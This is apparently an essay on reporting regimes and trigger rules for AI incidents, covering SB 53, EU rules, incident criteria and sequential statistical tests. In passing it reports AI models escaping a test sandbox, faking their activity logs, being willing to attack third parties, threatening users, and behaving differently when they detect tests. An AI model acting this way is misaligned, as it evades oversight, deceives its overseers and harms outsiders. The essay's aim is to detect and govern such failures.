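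A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies them has the model. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The 72-hour figure for New York comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting. The EU deadlines in the table belong to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which won't apply until December 2027 or later. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

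SB 53 did not cover the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so the breach could have qualified only under the law's deception clause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law excludes safety evaluations, and OpenAI was testing its models. But the exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, the state could perhaps have argued that the deception clause applied, but only if the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

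Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Stricter definitions would help only if companies follow them, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing definitions.

Capability thresholds can take effect before any harm occurs. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards or a pause if a model shows it in tests. But outsiders may be unable to enforce the promise. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near such thresholds. The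 thresholds also depend on tests, and models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues drew up eight criteria from AI law and from rules in public health, finance and cybersecurity, and tried to find out whether criteria like these catch the incidents they should. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the law excludes it, as it may for military systems. The assessor then escalates a few kinds of incident at once, including help with weapons of mass destruction and theft of a model's weights. For the rest, the assessor groups incidents that share a cause, scores the harm from 1 to 5, and considers whether the harm crosses borders or can be reversed and whether the incident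 was a near miss. The result is "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information, or "discard".

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers using Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
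| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook | Alert |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting systems | Discard |
| Alleged failure to warn police about a chatbot user who later attacked a school | Discard |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to classify. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but each image alone would score only 2 or 3 for severity, and escalation normally requires a 4. Both cases escalated because the criteria let assessors group many small harms and score them together. Even then, neither case met the scale's numerical definition of level 4 in any category, so the researchers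 must also have relied on their own judgement.

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current laws would miss incidents, one of which is that the laws mostly require confirmed harm. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights only if somebody dies or is injured, but a developer who knows about the theft may be unable to see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would require a report without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

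Laws also assess each incident separately, so thousands of small harms from one fault may never qualify. EU financial firms, by contrast, must add together computer failures with the same root cause.

Another problem is the choice of thresholds. A developer can't easily detect a violation of fundamental-rights law in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion are easy to check but so high that a breach could affect 10,000 users, and cause documented psychological harm to some of them, without reaching either figure. The EU's rules for banks are a better model because they use several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

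The fourth reason is that laws are triggered by events, and standing harms involve no distinct event. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling these harms as banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and acts when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI counts signs of psychosis or mania while Anthropic counts conversations that could disempower the user. They would then have to measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. No one could set a tolerance or decide what increase requires a report until both steps were done.

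In their view, the useful trigger is an abnormal change in a harm, not its presence. That would keep the rule from being triggered constantly, but a harm can be steady and still far too large. The old silica limit allowed much the same amount of dust for 45 years. A tolerance should therefore cap both the level of a harm and its growth.

The stress test covers only ten incidents, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Ten well-documented incidents also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise among the thousands of minor incident reports a regulator might receive.

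### How much evidence should come first?

Tightening a rule before harm is confirmed means relying on weaker evidence, and AI researchers disagree about when that is justified. The dispute grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

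The same month, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a law based on a misunderstanding may do more harm than good. The paper called for research into how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It also called for more disclosure by developers, early-warning systems, and a blueprint that matches possible developments to responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree on what to do if it does.

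Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy at the time were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against demanding too much evidence. It contends that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing because a court may later see the documents.

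Some harms are also hard to measure, and others haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food safety, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

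Two objections to such rules are that they burden developers and that they could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply to the first that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and to the second that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, evidence will be guiding policy, as it should. The second reply is convincing, but the first overlooks the burden on the people who read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking large numbers of alerts takes a lot of staff time. At Washington's airport, the close calls with helicopters were hard to find among the other reports.

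The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy, and by 2025 many of them were recommending mandatory disclosure of safety practices. SB 53 takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy while giving the government some power to check companies' claims.

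People still disagree about substantive limits. After the 2026 breaches, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that events had proved the critics wrong. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret it. The breaches are strong evidence that models can break into real systems, but they did not cause mass casualties, the harm that the bill's opponents had wanted evidence of. Direct evidence of that harm might come only from a catastrophe. In that case, a standard that requires such evidence can't prevent the first catastrophe.

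It makes more sense for the required evidence to depend on the cost of the response. Suppose a failure would do $1 billion of damage and a two-week pause costing $10 million would prevent it. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the failure is above 1%. A permanent restriction costing $500 million would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50%. An uncertain warning can therefore justify the pause but not the restriction.

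### A rule in three parts

A trigger rule can follow this principle by letting weak evidence start a modest, temporary response and making permanent changes depend on an investigation. Consider an AI assistant that talks with people and carries out tasks on their computers. Its developer and a regulator have agreed on a safety specification and add the following rule, in which the numbers are only illustrative.

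| Evidence | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An event that the world model had ruled out | The assistant reaches a computer to which it should have had no route | Pause the affected function at once and investigate |
| A harm that can be counted | The assistant permanently deletes a user's files by mistake | Add it to a sequential test, and investigate if the alarm sounds |
| A standing harm | The assistant confirms users' false beliefs | Compare its frequency with an agreed tolerance every six months |

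The first part covers a single event that justifies a large change of mind because it suggests the prediction behind the safety claim was wrong. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes something similar. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours.

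Many trivial events weaken a claim slightly, so a rule that orders a pause needs a narrower trigger. Before release, the developer could list the events it rules out, meaning those it gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and pause if one happens. If it lists 100 independent events and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, at least one will happen in about 10% of years. An unnecessary pause about once a decade seems acceptable. Events that nobody thought to list should also count as ruled out, or a developer could avoid pauses by considering fewer possibilities.

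The pause should apply only to the affected function and end after a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless investigators find a fault. Publicity does not affect the decision. If the assistant deletes a celebrity's files, that deletion is counted like any other, even if it leads the news, because the specification allows for occasional deletions.

For that count, suppose one permanent deletion per million tasks is acceptable, ten are unacceptable, and the chances of a false alarm and a missed alarm should each be 1%. Wald's sequential test then adds 2.303 to the score for each deletion, subtracts 9 for each million tasks, and triggers tightening when the score reaches 4.595.

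| Deletions since the test began | Alarm if they all occur within | All-clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 511,000 tasks |
| 1 | Never | 766,000 tasks |
| 2 | 1,100 tasks | 1.02 million tasks |
| 3 | 257,000 tasks | 1.28 million tasks |
| 4 | 513,000 tasks | 1.53 million tasks |

One deletion never triggers the alarm. Two trigger it only if both occur within about 1,100 tasks of the start, because together they add 4.605, barely more than the alarm level. It usually takes three or more deletions to trigger the alarm. If the true rate is ten deletions per million tasks, the alarm sounds after roughly 400,000 tasks on average, by which time about four users have lost files.

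After an all-clear, the test starts again from zero. At the acceptable rate, false alarms are on average at least 65 million tasks apart. A system that causes four deletions per million tasks has a nearly even chance of passing one round of the test but is unlikely to pass five in a row. If the developer and regulator also want to detect a doubling of the acceptable rate quickly, they can run a second test alongside the first and accept some extra false alarms.

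Standing harms need a different method because they don't produce separate events to count. Suppose the agreed tolerance is that the assistant seriously reinforces a false belief in one conversation in 2,000. Every six months, reviewers check a random sample of 200,000 conversations, which would contain about 100 such cases at the tolerated rate. They require a revision if the whole 95% confidence interval for the number of cases is above 100. If they find 110 cases, the interval runs from about 89 to 131, so the excess could be due to chance. If they find 130, it runs from about 108 to 152, so the developer has to make a revision.

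Real chatbots might fail such a review. Sharma and colleagues counted potential rather than actual harm, and found it in about one Claude conversation in 1,300. At that rate, the sample would contain about 154 cases. According to Gomez and colleagues, the same study found that such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Reviewers should therefore also check the trend, and start an investigation if the rate rises at two reviews in a row, even if it stays within the tolerance.

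### Deciding what to repair

An alarm shows that something may be wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the world model, the specification or the verifier. To locate the fault, investigators need records of what the developer's world model predicted for each task, which limit applied and what the verifier checked. Most of today's assistants have no formal verifier, so developers use tests and automatic monitors instead.

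Suppose the alarm sounds after three deletions in 200,000 tasks. In each case the assistant had removed a folder that looked like a duplicate.

| What the records show | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted that a copy would remain, but none did | World model | Correct the prediction, then recheck every kind of task that relied on it |
| The model predicted the loss, but the specification protected only files marked as important | Specification | Extend it to all of a user's files |
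| The model predicted the loss and the specification forbade it, but the task ran anyway | Verifier | Fix the check and leave the limit alone |
| No fault in any of the three | None found | Treat the alarm as chance, unless people now want a lower limit |

Only one of these findings requires a tighter specification. The developer may still ban all deletions for a few weeks while investigators work, since the ban causes little disruption and is easy to lift.

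More than one part can be at fault. OpenAI's test environment had a single link to the outside, a service that fetched software packages, and the models being tested escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it. The world model was wrong about the isolation, and a stricter ban on attacking other companies would not have corrected that. But sealing the environment would still leave the models willing to attack a third party to finish a test. Anthropic eventually reached the same conclusion about its own breaches. After finding one fault, investigators can check for others by recreating the event with only that fault repaired and seeing whether the harm happens again.

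If they do find a fault, other developers may have it too. Ortega would let the government agency investigate the cause and then require every relevant company to make the repair. That would share the lesson quickly, but a separate investigator, like the NTSB in aviation, would be more likely to notice if the agency's own rules had contributed to the failure.

### Where the rule could fail

The sequential test becomes less reliable when the developer misses deletions. If a developer learns of only one deletion in ten, a system that causes ten per million appears to cause one, and the test will pass it about 99% of the time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. If a developer relied on monitors alone and missed that share of the deletions, the chance of passing the same system would rise from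 about 1% to about 12%.

Deliberate silence is harder to correct for. Developers are usually the first to see a danger, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers also have the least reason to report it. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed reported responses to AI incidents in 9,705 database entries. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, they argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators need. Their data can't show how often this happens, because the entries record what organisations reportedly did and not whether it worked. Automatic logs that outsiders can inspect, user reports and random audits would each make harms harder to hide.

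Tests before release can't replace this count, because a model may detect them and behave differently. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests, and deletes files once per million tasks when it detects a test and ten times per million otherwise. Testers will see about 1.9 deletions per million tasks, and the model will pass the sequential test more than nine times in ten. The score should therefore include only real use. Tests are still worth running, because the first part of the rule applies if a model does something in a test that its developer had ruled out.

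Restarting the test with each new version would delay the alarm. If the developer does this every 100,000 tasks, a version that causes ten deletions per million tasks has only an 8% chance of setting off the alarm before it is replaced. A series of equally bad versions would run for about 1.2 million tasks on average before an alarm, three times as long as with an uninterrupted test. The score should therefore carry over from one version to the next. A CUSUM stops a good old version from building up credit for a bad new one. When the alarm sounds, investigators can check whether one version caused most of the harm.

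A developer can also lower the measured failure rate by adding harmless tasks to the total. Suppose the assistant performs a million risky tasks and deletes files in ten of them. If the developer adds nine million harmless tasks, such as telling the time, the overall rate falls to one per million, although the risky tasks are as dangerous as before. Anthropic's breach rate fell this way when the company searched a wider range of records, though nobody was trying to mislead. The specification should define which tasks count and set a separate test for each kind of risky task.

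The numerator needs a definition too. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a single bug deletes the files of 100 users in an hour, counting 100 deletions sets off the alarm at once, while counting one does not. Counting one suits the test better, because the test assumes that harms occur independently, but 100 people have still lost their files. A sensible compromise is to enter the bug once in the test and to investigate separately any single cause that harms more than, say, 20 people.

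Most of these choices affect how much risk users bear, so they are partly political. Developers know the technology best but gain from lenient thresholds. Legislators have more authority, but a threshold written into law, such as the 50 deaths in SB 53, is slow to change. Developers could propose the numbers, with the data behind them, and a regulator could approve or reject them after hearing from users and independent experts. Most importantly, everyone should agree on the thresholds before the first results come in, and nobody should be able to change them during an investigation. Otherwise a company could remove a threshold when one of its models comes close to it.

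The sequential test is useless for the gravest harms. If a specification allows one mass-casualty event per billion tasks, a clean record could support that limit only after about three billion tasks, and the test could not trigger until at least the second catastrophe. For such harms, the first part of the rule has to respond to precursors, such as a model that disables its monitor or gives someone real help with a biological weapon. Even that response may come too late, because a developer can pause a model on its own computers but can't recall weights that a thief has already copied. Capability thresholds are therefore still needed, because they can require better security before there is a dangerous model to steal.
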